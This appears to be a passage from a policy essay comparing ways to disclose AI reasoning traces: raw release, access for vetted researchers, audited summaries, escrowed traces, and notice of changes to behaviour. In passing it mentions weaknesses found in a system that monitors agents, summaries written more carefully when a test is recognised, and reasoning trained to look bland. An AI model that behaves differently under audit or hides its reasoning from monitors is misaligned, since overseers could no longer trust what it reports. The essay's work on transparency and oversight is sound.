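| Proposal | Who supports it | Help to distillers | Pressure on training | Whom the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces for all users | Developers who protested on Google's forum; DeepSeek already does it | High | High | The provider, to show the real trace |
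| Raw traces for vetted researchers | METR; the EU code; *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* | Low if the traces stay secure | Low to moderate | The researchers, and whoever selects the material |
| Audited summaries | No detailed plan; Ding and colleagues' rewritten traces come closest | Low | Low | The auditor |
| Traces kept for later inspection | *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, for regulators | Very low | Moderate | The provider, to keep the key |
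| Notice of changes to behaviour | Critics of Fable 5; Anthropic, for its safeguards | Very low | None | The provider, to report its own changes |

Releasing raw traces to everyone would help developers most, but for a provider's newest model, the risks of distillation and of pressure on training are both serious. The case for release is much stronger for an older model that open-weight rivals have matched, provided the company also has a firm rule against training on traces.

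*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes more limited disclosure, with full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work and different kinds of access for researchers and regulators. A hospital could get readable traces under a contract that limits how many it receives and what it does with them. This is the best of the proposals for a business that has to explain its decisions, but it doesn't help a small developer whose travel assistant books the wrong night.

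Vetted researchers need far fewer traces than a distiller does. The Hugging Face investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, while the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described involved millions of exchanges. Ordinary users benefit only indirectly, when researchers find a fault and the provider fixes it, and someone still has to check the fix. When METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hadn't verified this.

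A company that picks which transcripts to share with researchers can leave out the worst ones, even if it shares the rest unedited. Researchers should be able to draw their own random sample, or at least see a full list of all the transcripts.

A provider could instead have its summaries audited. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 traces at random, along with the summaries that users saw, and looks for omissions that could have changed a user's mind, such as the assumed date on the accountant's invoice. If 30 of the summaries have such an omission, the provider publishes a rate of 3%, plus or minus about one percentage point. The accountant still can't read the reasoning behind a particular invoice, but knows roughly how often summaries leave out something important.

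This would also give providers a better incentive, because one with a bad score would have to improve the model that writes the summaries and could leave the reasoning model alone. However, a random sample of real traces would expose customers' secrets to the auditor. The auditor could use test questions instead, but the provider might then write more careful summaries when it recognised a test. Sampling traces only from customers who had agreed to take part would be a reasonable compromise.

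Keeping traces for later inspection would help people like Lena, the loan applicant in Vienna, who need one trace long after the event. The bank already has the encrypted block and the provider has the key, but the provider has no duty to decrypt the block when a court or regulator asks, or to keep the key for as long as the bank has to keep its records.

Distillers would gain almost nothing from this, but it could still affect training. Korbak and colleagues warned that companies might train reasoning to avoid legal trouble, and they would have a reason to do so if traces could be used in court. Traces made bland by such training would also be worse evidence for Lena. The duty to keep traces would therefore work much better with a ban on grading them during training, and with outside researchers who can check that the provider obeys it.

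A useful disclosure rule would separate changes that affect everyone from those that affect a single request. A public log is enough for a new default, such as a lower level of effort. When a provider deliberately weakens one person's answer, the provider should disclose this in the response itself, as Anthropic now does. Providers shouldn't have to announce every change, because they adjust their systems constantly, and a customer who received forty notices a week would stop reading them. They also can't disclose faults they haven't noticed, such as the one that made Claude Code lose its reasoning.

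Users would still have to trust the provider to have reported everything. An inspector with internal access could check this by comparing the requests a safeguard flagged with the notices users received. For Fable 5's first two days, the inspector would have found no notices.
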